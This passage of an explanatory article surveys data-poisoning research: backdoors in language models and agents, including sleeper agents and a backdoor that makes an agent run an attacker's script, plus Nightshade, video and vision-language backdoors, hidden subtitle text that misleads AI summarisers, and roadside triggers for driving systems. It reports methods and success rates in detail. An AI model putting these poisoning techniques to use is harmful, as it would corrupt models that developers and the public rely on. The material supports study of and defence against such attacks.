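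Souly and colleagues also got mixed results. When they continued Pythia's pre-training on clean text alone, the German backdoor faded slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they fine-tuned Llama with all the poison at the start, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. They also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and in GPT-3.5-turbo about 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. They did not train their 72 gibberish models any further, so the 250-document result applies only to models straight out of pre-training. It does not show that backdoors survive fine-tuning, though some later papers cite it as evidence that they do.

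One possible explanation is that later training removes a backdoor most effectively when it covers the behaviour that the attacker corrupted. Safety training includes many harmful requests, and the simulated version included a lot of German, but ordinary fine-tuning contains nothing that resembles a trigger followed by gibberish. However, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors that survived safety training, especially in larger models. They had installed these by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which put them in a much stronger position than someone who posts web pages.

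The most complete test so far, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The researchers built agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then put each model through clean fine-tuning, preference training and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks.

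Each agent had 32 attempts at every triggered prompt, which counted as a success if at least one attempt contained the malicious command. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target's machine. The success rate was 92.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was instead a rare string hidden in material the agent read, the 4-billion model's rate was only 10.5%. The later stages made little difference in either case.

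The wording of the poison mattered more than the later training. The successful documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for instance in a note about a software update. When the poison was sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the attack's success rate with the file path on the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a learned response more easily than a learned belief.

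Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. After fine-tuning, their 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the planted preference, and their 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in model size, fine-tuning data and type of poison, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

### From 250 documents to a real attack

Harder behaviours may require much more poison than gibberish does. Hu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 poisoned documents, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document experiment. After all the later training, only 1.4% of triggered prompts led the agent to issue the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. In a run with 20 times as much poison, the figure was 0.8%. Both figures come from single runs and are evidently noisy, but they are far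 below the near-total success of the gibberish attack.

Anthropic says it is also unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In the agent experiments, attacks were more successful on larger models, which suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. But all three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest also had far more clean text per parameter. Today's largest models are far larger than any in these studies. The 11 trillion tokens in the estimate that NIST cites are about 42 times the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

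All of these experiments also start with the poison already in the training set. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues measured for comments on web pages, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, or about 6,300 if every page had comments. Even these figures are optimistic for the attacker, because the measured comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish.

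## What can uploaded pictures and video do to a model trained on them?

AI companies train on very large amounts of uploaded video. In June 2025 Google confirmed that it trains Gemini, its general-purpose model, and Veo, its video generator, on some of the videos on YouTube, which it owns, according to PetaPixel's *YouTubers Surprised That Google Uses Their Videos to Train AI Models* (2025). YouTube holds more than 20 billion videos, and it is unclear how many Google uses. People who upload videos cannot opt out, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*.

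Other companies use YouTube videos too, although YouTube's chief executive says the site's terms forbid it. An investigation by The Atlantic found at least 15 million YouTube videos in more than a dozen datasets that technology companies had compiled or used (Nieman Lab, 2025). Microsoft researchers compiled one of these datasets, HD-VILA-100M, which Meta, Tencent, ByteDance and Snap then used in their own research. Runway, which makes a video generator, compiled another. An internal Runway spreadsheet lists thousands of channels that the company had marked as high quality. A new channel from an unknown uploader would probably not have made that list, so an attacker has to consider how a developer chooses videos as well as how many it collects.

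Creators are also fighting this practice in court. In April 2026, three YouTube channels sued Apple over Panda-70M, an index of YouTube clips that Apple researchers had mentioned in a paper on video generation (Android Authority, *Apple sued for allegedly scraping 70 million YouTube videos*). Apple replied that the videos were never locked down (Chawake, 2026, *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*). On 12 October, MediaPost reported that the creators could proceed with their claim (*Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). Musicians are suing Google over its music model Lyria 3, Antipov reported in June (2026, *Загрузил песню на YouTube — обучил ИИ-конкурента*). The suits concern permission, not poisoning, but a ruling against the companies could reduce the amount of video they take from strangers.

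### Where the labels come from

A text-to-video model learns from clips paired with captions. During training, a program adds random noise to a clip, and the model has to work out what the noise was, using the caption as a guide. In the form that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, give, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, T(c), t)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

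Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the noisy clip in compressed form, $t$ is the noise level, $c$ is the caption, $T$ turns the caption into numbers, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise. A model that estimates the noise well can start from pure noise and a caption and produce a new clip. The caption specifies what the clip should show, much as the label "stop" does for a photograph of a traffic sign, although the caption is an input to the model and so isn't a label in the same sense.

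An uploader who supplies both the clip and its text controls the whole training example. How often this happens depends on where the developer gets the text.

| Part of the upload | How a developer might use it | What can weaken the uploader's control |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | As the pictures a model learns to recognise or generate | Compression, resizing, choosing only some frames |
| Sound | To train audio models, or to make a transcript | Noise removal, transcription errors |
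| Title, description and tags | As a caption, or to find videos on a subject | Captions written by another model |
| Subtitles | As a transcript, or as text for a language model | Transcribing the sound instead |

Subtitles are the easiest part of a video to misuse, because the uploader can write anything in them and few viewers read the file. Language models have been trained on subtitles from The David Pakman Show, a political talk show, according to a Wired report cited by Nieman Lab. If the developer transcribes the audio instead, the uploader can still choose the words but has to say them aloud, where viewers will hear them.

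### Nightshade

The best-documented attack on a generative model through uploaded pictures is Nightshade, a program that artists can run on their work before they post it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Nightshade* as a deterrent to companies that ignore requests not to scrape. If it works, a model trained on the altered pictures produces something else when asked for a dog, even without a special trigger in the prompt.

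The attack works because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the set. An attacker who cares only about dragons therefore has to compete only with the pictures of dragons.

The researchers first tried simply giving pictures of cats captions about dogs. They trained a model from scratch on 1 million pictures, including an average of 2,260 clean ones related to each concept they attacked. After they added 500 mismatched pairs, people judged that the model failed on the concept 82% of the time. However, an automatic check of whether each caption matched its picture caught 89% of the poisoned pairs, while also flagging 10% of the clean ones.

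Nightshade avoids the mismatch. To poison "dog", the program starts with a real photograph of a dog and a caption that is clearly about dogs. It then asks an image generator for "a photo of cat" and alters the dog photograph slightly, so that the generator's features for it come close to those of the cat:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|F(x+\delta)-F(x^{a})\|_2^2 + \alpha \max\left(\|\delta\|_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\; 0\right).$$

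In this formula, $x$ is the dog photograph, $\delta$ is the alteration, $x^{a}$ is the generated cat and $F$ turns a picture into features. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The second term penalises any difference above the limit $p$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. As in *Poison Frogs*, the picture and its text look right to a person, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with something close to a cat.

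Nightshade also increases the effect of each poisoned picture. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary a lot, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. The generated cats are all close to the model's typical cat, so the poisoned pictures shift the model in the same direction.

With 50 poisoned pictures per concept, the attack succeeded 70–80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84% of the time. An attempt counted as a success if a classifier labelled the generated picture as something other than what the prompt specified, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models. The results cover the model trained from scratch and three existing models, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, that the researchers trained further on 100,000 new pictures. When the attacker used a different model from the developer's to make the 200 poisoned pictures, at least 72% of attempts still succeeded.

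These small numbers depend on how many clean pictures related to the concept are also in the training data. When Shan and colleagues added more clean pictures, the number of poisoned ones needed for 90% success rose in proportion, staying at about 2% of the clean ones. This matches the previous section's calculation for ordinary subjects. The three existing models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. If the 2% rule held at that scale, poisoning such a model from the start of its training would take about 20,000 pictures per concept.

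The attack on existing models needed far fewer poisoned pictures because it targeted a small later update. If the 100,000 new pictures in that update resembled the original data, only about 160 of them would have been related to a typical concept. The setting is realistic because developers do update models this way, but 100 poisoned pictures won't always be enough to corrupt a large image generator. The effect of the poison fades slowly. After the researchers poisoned one model with 500 pictures and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still worked 84% of the time.

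The damage also spreads to related ideas. Poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky", and poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist the attack did not target. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by replacing one word in users' prompts.

Shan and colleagues also report that poisoning 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, ruined one model's output even for unrelated prompts. The update contained 25,000 poisoned pictures and 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the data was poisoned. Even a large group of artists would find it very hard to supply that share.

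### Removing the alteration

Anyone, including people who want to remove Nightshade's alterations, can download the program and make examples of them. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such examples to train a network that estimates the alteration in a picture. If the estimate contains more than a set amount of information, LightShed treats the picture as poisoned and subtracts the estimate from it (*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, 2025). LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones.

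A more general method may not need to learn a particular tool's pattern, as LightShed does. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes. The schemes did not include Nightshade, but they did include Mist, a similar tool meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. On Mist, the simple instruction worked better than LightShed. The researchers also tried and failed to design alterations that would survive their method.

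Shan and colleagues argue that detection would still help artists, because a developer who discards every Nightshade picture has stopped training on their work. LightShed weakens this argument because it cleans the pictures so that the developer can use them. Releasing a better version of Nightshade doesn't protect copies that a scraper has already saved. Artists still have some protection because a developer would have to run the cleaning program on millions or billions of pictures, most of them unaltered.

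Detection and removal are equally bad for an attacker who wants to change a model rather than keep pictures out of it. By June 2025, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, the same research group's tool against style copying, more than 8.8 million times, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025). Download counts don't measure how many altered pictures reached a training set or what effect they had there.

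### Models that describe pictures

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures and learn from captions several sentences long. *Shadowcast* (2024) uses such captions to plant an argument in a model, as well as a wrong name for what a picture shows. To make a model call junk food healthy, an attacker takes a picture of a healthy meal, has one model describe it, and has a second rewrite the description to stress how healthy the food is. The attacker then alters the picture, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model being trained processes it like a picture of junk food.

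As few as 50 such pairs were enough, and the attack also worked on models with a different design. An ordinary person could post pairs like these. *Shadowcast* shows a poisoned model giving bad dietary advice in fluent, reasonable-sounding text, which a user may find harder to spot than a picture of a cat in place of a dog.

Later work on vision-language models has concentrated on backdoors. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that work even when the poisoned data look unlike the developer's own, so the attacker doesn't need to have seen the training set. *CBV* (2026) plants backdoors with normal-looking images and assumes the attacker knows nothing about the model. But in its scenario the attacker publishes a complete poisoned dataset and waits for someone to download it, which gives the attacker far more control than scattering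 pictures across the web.

### Backdoors in video models

Attacks that work on pictures can fail on video. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) applied an existing clean-label attack to UCF-101, a set of short clips of 101 human actions. The attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on small pictures but 1.1% of the time on the clips. The trigger was harder to learn because the clips had larger frames, more classes and fewer examples of each class.

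Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a stronger trigger. They trained a clean model on the same clips and searched for a small patch that pushed its answers towards one chosen action, such as applying eye make-up. They then added faint noise to real eye make-up videos, which made the action harder for a model to recognise, and pasted the patch into the corner of the frames. The label "applying eye make-up" was still correct. A model trained on these videos could reduce its loss by relying on the patch.

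Researchers poisoned 30 of the 101 make-up videos in a training set, about 0.3% of all the clips. The patch they added covered less than 1% of each frame. When they later put it on videos of other actions, the model classified 82.2% of them as eye make-up. The rate ranged from 70.2% to 91.3% across ten target actions, and it was about 81% on HMDB-51, another set of action clips.

The attack worked best when 20–70% of the videos in the chosen class were poisoned, and it failed almost completely at 100%. The patch was built to resemble normal make-up videos, and the researchers suspect that the model doesn't learn what those look like when no clean ones are left. The paper also reports 68.1% success with 0.001% of the dataset poisoned, but that would be less than one video, so the figure is presumably a misprint.

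An uploader could easily post 30 correctly labelled videos, but the attacker in this experiment also had the training data and knew the design of the network. UCF-101 is also tiny by current standards. Whether 30 videos would still be enough among millions depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned videos or a fixed share of the training data. Researchers have tested this question for text, but it wasn't tested in this experiment.

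Wang and colleagues describe *BadVideo* as the first backdoor against text-to-video models. When the user's prompt contains a trigger, the model produces the requested scene with something harmful in the background. For example, half of an insult appears early in the clip and the other half later, so each frame looks harmless on its own. To make such clips for training, the researchers had a language model write descriptions of the first and last frames, generated both frames, and had a video model generate the frames in between.

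The researchers fine-tuned two open models, LaVie and Open-Sora, on 1,000 clips, 200 of which they had poisoned. The clips came from a subset of Panda-70M, the dataset in the Apple lawsuit. People who watched the results found the harmful content in 79.5–93.5% of triggered videos, depending on the model and the type of content. When the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean clips, the attack's success rate stayed above 80%, as measured by an automatic judge.

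Making all 200 poisoned clips cost about $6 in computing time. Getting them into a training set would be much harder. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the fine-tuning for a customer, as in *BadNets*, and so can poison a fifth of the data and repeat it 200 times. An uploader can do neither, and would also need the trigger to appear in the caption, which they could arrange only if the developer used their text.

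The experiment's results on checking video are more relevant to uploads. Moderation systems often examine one frame at a time. When the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 16 frames from each poisoned video and told it to look for harmful content spread over time, it detected 52% of the videos. Without that instruction it detected 12%, and two models built for moderation detected none. A developer who screened training clips with similar tools would probably miss many poisoned ones.

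### Does the poison survive a video platform?

A video platform compresses each upload and usually makes several versions at different sizes. A developer may then cut the video into clips, keep only some frames, shrink them and write new captions. These steps can damage a pattern that depends on exact pixel values.

Compressing pictures removes some poisons but not others. One family of availability attacks adds faint noise to pictures, and saving those pictures as JPEGs or converting them to greyscale brings a model's accuracy back close to normal. The poisons in *Shadowcast* still worked after compression and after the random changes that developers commonly make to training pictures. Even patterns meant to last can be fragile. Pleimling and colleagues destroyed VINE, a recent invisible watermark, by cropping 0.7% off the picture.

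In the closest test for video, Zhao and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and resampled frames during training. The attack's success rate fell from 82.2% to 56.3%. Video compression might weaken the attack more, because it saves space partly by discarding small changes between frames, and the pixels in the attack's patch change from frame to frame. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested compression.

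Training on only some of a video's frames shouldn't weaken the attack much when the patch is in all of them. One of the networks that Zhao and colleagues attacked used only every fifth frame. A message split between two parts of a clip is more vulnerable, since the developer may keep one part and drop the other. Attackers can also exploit frame selection when the model is in use. Despite its title, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of evasion, not an attack on training. The attack targets the step in which a model picks the frames it will look at before it answers a question.

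Automatic recaptioning replaces the uploader's text, so it should stop attacks that rely on a false caption or a trigger word. It does little against Nightshade, which alters the picture itself. When Shan and colleagues used BLIP, a captioning model, to recaption every picture, the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. BLIP usually captioned an altered picture of a dog as a dog or something related, which is the caption the attacker wanted.

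Some researchers have also altered pictures so that a captioning model writes false captions for them. This worked on captioning models hosted by Microsoft and Google, and the false captions poisoned other models trained on them. Simple changes to the pictures undid most of these attacks, unless the attacker had prepared for such changes.

Plainly visible content probably survives compression and captioning better than faint patterns do, because both processes are meant to preserve what a video shows. A clearly filmed but misleading demonstration should therefore come through intact, much as false product claims survived when a language model rewrote web text. None of the experiments described here posted poisoned content on a real video platform, downloaded it again and trained a model on the result, so their success rates may be higher than an attacker using such a platform would achieve.

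### F4mi's subtitles

In 2025, F4mi, a YouTuber who covers technology, added junk text to the subtitles of her videos on YouTube itself. She wanted to stop people who copy a video's subtitles, have a chatbot rewrite them, and publish the result as their own video; she was not targeting a model in training. PC Gamer's *One YouTuber has been poisoning AI tools that access her videos* describes how she hid the junk between the real lines. She took it from public-domain books and replaced many of the words with synonyms so that software would not recognise it.

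F4mi wrote the subtitles in a format called .ass, which can set the position, size and transparency of each piece of text. She made the junk text invisible and converted the file to a format that YouTube accepts. Viewers saw normal subtitles, but a program that downloaded the file also got the junk text. ChatGPT and some other tools then produced summaries with invented content. This is an attack on a model's input when the model is used. Neither PC Gamer nor Hackaday, which also covered the case, reports that the text entered a training set or changed a model.

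The junk subtitles would be fairly easy to defeat in either setting. A tool that transcribes the sound bypasses them, and a commenter on Hackaday's article pointed out that a program could work out which text would be visible on screen and keep only that. The heavy subtitle files also crashed some viewers' phones, so F4mi left the junk only in the track labelled as UK English and uploaded a clean one for Australia. Summarising tools then began to read the Australian track and worked normally again.

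## Can objects beside a road teach a driving system the wrong lesson?

Car makers get video from their cars, which record the roads they drive on, and use some of it to train the next version of their driving software. Someone who changes what stands beside a road can therefore change the training data without handling any files.

### From the road to the training set and back

Cars made by Rivian, an American electric carmaker, send pre-tagged moments of driving to the company's servers. Software sorts and labels them, and Rivian uses them to train a large driving model. The company then trains smaller models to copy the large one, a process called distillation, and runs the smaller models in its cars. Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said a "data policy" identifies "important and interesting events" for training, according to Fortune (2025).

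Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* describes hundreds of Tesla workers in a Utah office who watch clips from cars using Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, annotate good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data helps train* describes a patented way to choose recordings. When the car's main network can't confidently classify a situation, a second network helps decide whether the sensor data would be useful for training. The patent doesn't show that Tesla uses this method.

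Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers but now has far more miles of fully autonomous driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic that flags poor driving in records of that autonomous driving. Waymo generates a better alternative for each flagged event, trains on it, and tests the result in a simulator. It releases the new version only after a safety review.

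An outsider has the most influence over what the cars record, and less over which recordings are selected for training. A car that waits normally at a red light has done nothing interesting, so its recording may never leave the car, although an attacker could try to stage something unusual. Automatic labels may be easier to influence than human ones, since an object that fools the labelling model would produce a wrong label. Retraining and release happen inside the company.

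Uploaded videos may also affect a driving system through its simulator. Waymo (2026) generates simulated streets with a system built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pre-trained on a very large and varied set of videos. If those include videos from the public, an uploader could in principle affect the simulated scenes used to train and test the driving system. None of the experiments described here examined this.

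### The billboard experiment

In *Bait and Switch* (2020), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested an attack that works entirely through what a car's camera sees. The target is a model that reads traffic lights. Its developer trained it in town A and retrains it in town B, where the lights look different.

While the cars collect data in town B, the attacker uses electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights to show a different picture for each colour. In the experiment, a dog appeared with green, a cat with red and a fish with yellow. Human labellers honestly recorded the colour of every light. Once the retrained cars are in service, the attacker swaps the pictures, so that a cat appears with green, a fish with red and a dog with yellow.

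This attacker needs billboards at traffic lights the cars will pass, both during data collection and afterwards, and a way to synchronize the pictures with the lights. They can do this without access to the dataset, the labels or the model.

The researchers ran the experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator. Town A had 24 traffic lights and town B had 37. The simulated car recorded 60 images a second and kept those taken within 35 metres of a light. The model was ResNet18, a standard image network, with its last layer changed to classify lights as one of three colours. It was 99.57% accurate in town A but only 65.51% accurate in town B, so the developer had good reason to retrain it. After retraining on clean data, its accuracy in town B was 98.25%. The test images included billboards, so the pictures on them didn't by themselves make the model inaccurate.

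The researchers then retrained the model with billboards beside 3, 5, 9, 18 or all 37 lights. The table shows the model's accuracy after the attacker swaps the pictures.

| Lights poisoned | Share of town B's lights | At the poisoned lights | At lights across the town | Across the town, billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
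| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | 33.89% | 35% |

The researchers chose the poisoned lights at random and repeated the experiment only a few times (three according to the text, five according to a figure caption), so differences of a few points mean little.

The model applied what it had learned to lights that never had a billboard during training. With three of the 37 lights poisoned, its accuracy across the town fell to 85%. Other pictures also lowered accuracy, in one test from 99.28% to 64% with 18 lights poisoned.

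When every light was poisoned, the model did about as well as random guessing among three colours. If it had relied only on the pictures, it would have scored zero, because every swapped picture matched a wrong colour. It was therefore probably still using the lamp to some extent. The averages don't show which mistakes it made. With the experiment's pairings, a model that followed the picture would read red as yellow, yellow as green and green as red. Patel and colleagues also describe showing the "green" picture at a red light, which would be more dangerous, but the experiment didn't test that swap.

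Developers often retrain only the last few layers of a network, and this weakened the attack but didn't stop it. With 18 lights poisoned, accuracy at those lights was 73.66% when the researchers retrained about a fifth of the parameters, 65.66% when they retrained about two fifths, and 62.41% when they retrained all of them.

### Why honest labels don't prevent it

The billboard attack is a clean-label attack, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong, unlike in *BadNets*. Each label gives the correct colour but doesn't show which part of the picture the colour comes from.

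The billboard creates a **spurious correlation**, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data without causing it. A very simplified model of the traffic-light reader shows why training doesn't separate the two. Suppose the model gives each colour $c$ a score

$$s_c = w_L a_L\,[\text{lamp shows } c] + w_B a_B\,[\text{picture matches } c],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The values $a_L$ and $a_B$ are how strongly the lamp and the billboard stand out in the image, and training adjusts the weights $w_L$ and $w_B$. At a poisoned light, the lamp and the picture both add to the score of the correct colour. With the usual loss for classification, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

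$$\Delta w_L = \eta\, a_L (1-p), \qquad \Delta w_B = \eta\, a_B (1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to the correct colour. The two updates have the same form. They differ only in how strongly each object stands out, and a billboard can fill much more of the image than a lamp. If $a_B$ is twice $a_L$, each step raises the picture's contribution to the score four times as much as the lamp's.

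Both updates also shrink towards zero as $p$ approaches 1, so once the picture predicts the colour well, the model learns little more about the lamp. After the swap, the picture adds to the score of a wrong colour, and the model misreads the light whenever $w_B a_B$ exceeds $w_L a_L$.

At a light without a billboard, only $w_L$ grows. This fits the large drop in accuracy when the number of poisoned lights rose from 18 to 37. With 18 poisoned, the lamp was still the only useful clue at more than half the lights, but with 37, the model never had to rely on it. The calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because a real network is far more complicated and this one had already learned about lamps in town A.

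### What the simulation leaves out

The retraining data came from one small town, whereas large fleets cover many cities. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously, according to the title of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla announced in February 2026 that drivers had covered more than 8 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, the last billion in under two months, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026). Makers don't keep everything those cars record, but three poisoned lights would still be a tiny part of what they keep.

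It is hard to say how much this protects the model. As with a rare trigger phrase in text, clean data from other cities can't contradict a pattern that never appears there, such as a certain dog picture beside a red light. But every clean light strengthens the model's reliance on the lamp, which can weaken its reliance on the picture. Patel and colleagues always used 37 lights in total, so their results can't separate these effects.

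If a maker gives extra weight to data from a few streets, an attacker on those streets could control more of what the model learns. Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that staff mapped routes and trained the software on specific hazards before public demonstrations.

Maps and image cropping would probably make the billboard attack harder. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) lists traffic lights among the fixed objects that detailed digital maps contain. Such a map can't give a light's current colour, but a car can use it to work out where in the image to look. A system that classifies only a small crop around the lamp would exclude most billboards, whereas the simulated model could also learn from the surroundings. The protection may be weaker where a maker trains one system end to end, from camera images to driving decisions, as Rivian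 says it does. Lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar help less here than they do with obstacles, because they don't show which lamp is lit.

Clip selection could hinder the attacker both before and after the swap. During data collection, the poisoned scenes are routine stops at traffic lights, which a system that selects unusual events may leave out. After the swap, braking at a green light is just the sort of mistake these systems are built to select. A labeller would then record the light's true colour in a clip that shows the swapped picture, and retraining on that clip would weaken the false association. If the maker notices the mistakes and keeps the clips, the attack might last only until the next few software updates.

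An attacker with an electronic billboard may not need to poison anything. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks that use displays to show fake pedestrians or false speed limits to a car with an unpoisoned model, making the car brake or speed up. Poisoning has the advantage that the pictures shown later look harmless to people, but the attacker has to start much earlier and depends on the maker collecting the right clips.

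### Traffic cones and mud

The best-known physical trigger for lane detection is a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one lying down, close together near the edge of the neighbouring lane. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues chose cones because cones look normal on a road. They chose this arrangement because they could not find it in common traffic datasets.

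In the simpler version of the attack, the researchers digitally added the cones to images and redrew the lane lines to lead in the wrong direction. They poisoned 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in a public dataset and trained four types of lane detector on it. They measured error as the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one. With 20 poisoned images, 0.6% of the training set, the cones caused an average error of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees, depending on the detector. Models trained on clean data had an average error of at most 3.1 degrees when the cones were present. On roads without the cones, the poisoned models remained about as accurate as the clean ones.

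This attacker needs access to the files and the lane markings. Han and colleagues have in mind a dishonest data supplier or labelling company, which does not need to know what type of detector the customer will train.

In the second version, the markings look correct to anyone who checks the full-size images. It exploits the fact that developers usually shrink images before training. Starting from an ordinary image $s_0$ of, say, a right-hand bend, the attacker looks for an altered image

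$$s_0^{*} = \arg\min_{s} \left( \|s-s_0\|_2 + \|\text{scale}(s)-s_1^{t}\|_2 \right),$$

where $s_1^t$ is an image of a left-hand bend with the two cones, at the size used in training. The first term keeps the full-size image close to the original. The second makes the shrunken copy look like the left-hand bend. A person who checks the full-size image sees a right-hand bend with correct markings and no cones, but the model trains on a left-hand bend with cones and markings for a right-hand one.

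On triggered images, this version shifted the predicted direction by an average of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees. The attacker has to know how the developer shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors the researchers examined used one of two common methods, so an attacker could prepare images for both. A developer who inspected the images after shrinking would see that they don't match their labels. Although the labels are correct for the full-size images, the attacker still has to supply specially made files, which a camera photographing real cones doesn't produce.

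Han and colleagues also placed real cones in front of a Baidu Apollo test car and a small unmanned vehicle, both running poisoned models. In one test, the small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into trees beside the road. A trigger added by software worked as a physical object, as the Post-it note did in *BadNets*, though the tests don't give a success rate.

An outsider could set up the same cones for passing cars to record, but if the lanes in those recordings were marked correctly, the cones would do no harm unless their presence also predicted which way the lane bends. The attacker would have to place them only at left-hand bends during data collection and at a right-hand bend later, much as in the billboard attack. Han and colleagues did not test this.

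*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that uses spots resembling mud on the road or the camera lens. The spots are shapeless because an object with a fixed shape looks different as a car moves past it. Software generates the spots for the training images, so the attacker needs access to the files during training, and real mud can serve only as the later trigger. The paper reports an average attack success rate 25.15% higher than that of other attacks, in tests that included physical tests.

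### Driving models that use language

Some driving systems now include a model that handles both language and images. Waymo uses one to interpret rare scenes. It was trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can prompt the car to take another route even if the lane is clear. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Model Development* describes models that reason about driving decisions and are open for other developers to use.

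In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the fine-tuning data of similar models to try to make them respond too slowly. They overlaid faint reflections of objects such as cars and birds on 10% of the training images and added a long, irrelevant opening to the matching answers. The attacker needs access to both the images and the answers.

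The attack success rate ranged from 0% to about 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added text. In one case, the average answer grew from 176.7 words to 228.8. Longer answers take more time to produce, but the study did not show that this delayed any manoeuvre. A model that writes 177 words about an ordinary scene would already be slow for decisions such as emergency braking.

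In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined two triggers. They used an image generator to paint graffiti onto walls in the training images, and they translated the accompanying instructions, for example from English to Chinese. The backdoor was meant to activate only when both triggers appeared together. They poisoned 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the data. On average, the attack succeeded 86.67% of the time with a smaller model and 90% with a larger one, and the backdoor activated without the full trigger in at most 0.19% of cases.

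On ordinary inputs, the poisoned models scored better than clean ones on most measures, so a developer looking for a drop in quality would miss the attack. But the attacker also has to control the training files and answers and change the language of the instructions while the car is in use, and someone who paints a wall can do neither. If the maker writes the instructions inside the car, real graffiti would supply only one of the trigger's two parts.

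### Poisoned shapes in public lidar datasets

A lidar sensor produces a point cloud, a set of points in space that outlines nearby objects. Developers who don't have enough of this data may download public datasets and generate more examples from them with software. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker contributes damaged files to such a dataset. The attacker keeps the correct labels and doesn't need access to the developer's computers, but must supply files.

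The researchers trained a classifier to tell two types of object apart, using 1,500 examples of each. They deleted a random half of the points from some examples of one type, then counted how many more objects of that type the classifier missed. With 40% of the examples poisoned, the extra misses were 5.8% of the test set. They rose to 17.6% when the researchers trained a generator on the poisoned data and then trained the classifier on the generator's synthetic shapes. Half of the 600 test objects belonged to the attacked type, so 17.6% of the test set is about 106 of those 300 objects, or 35%.

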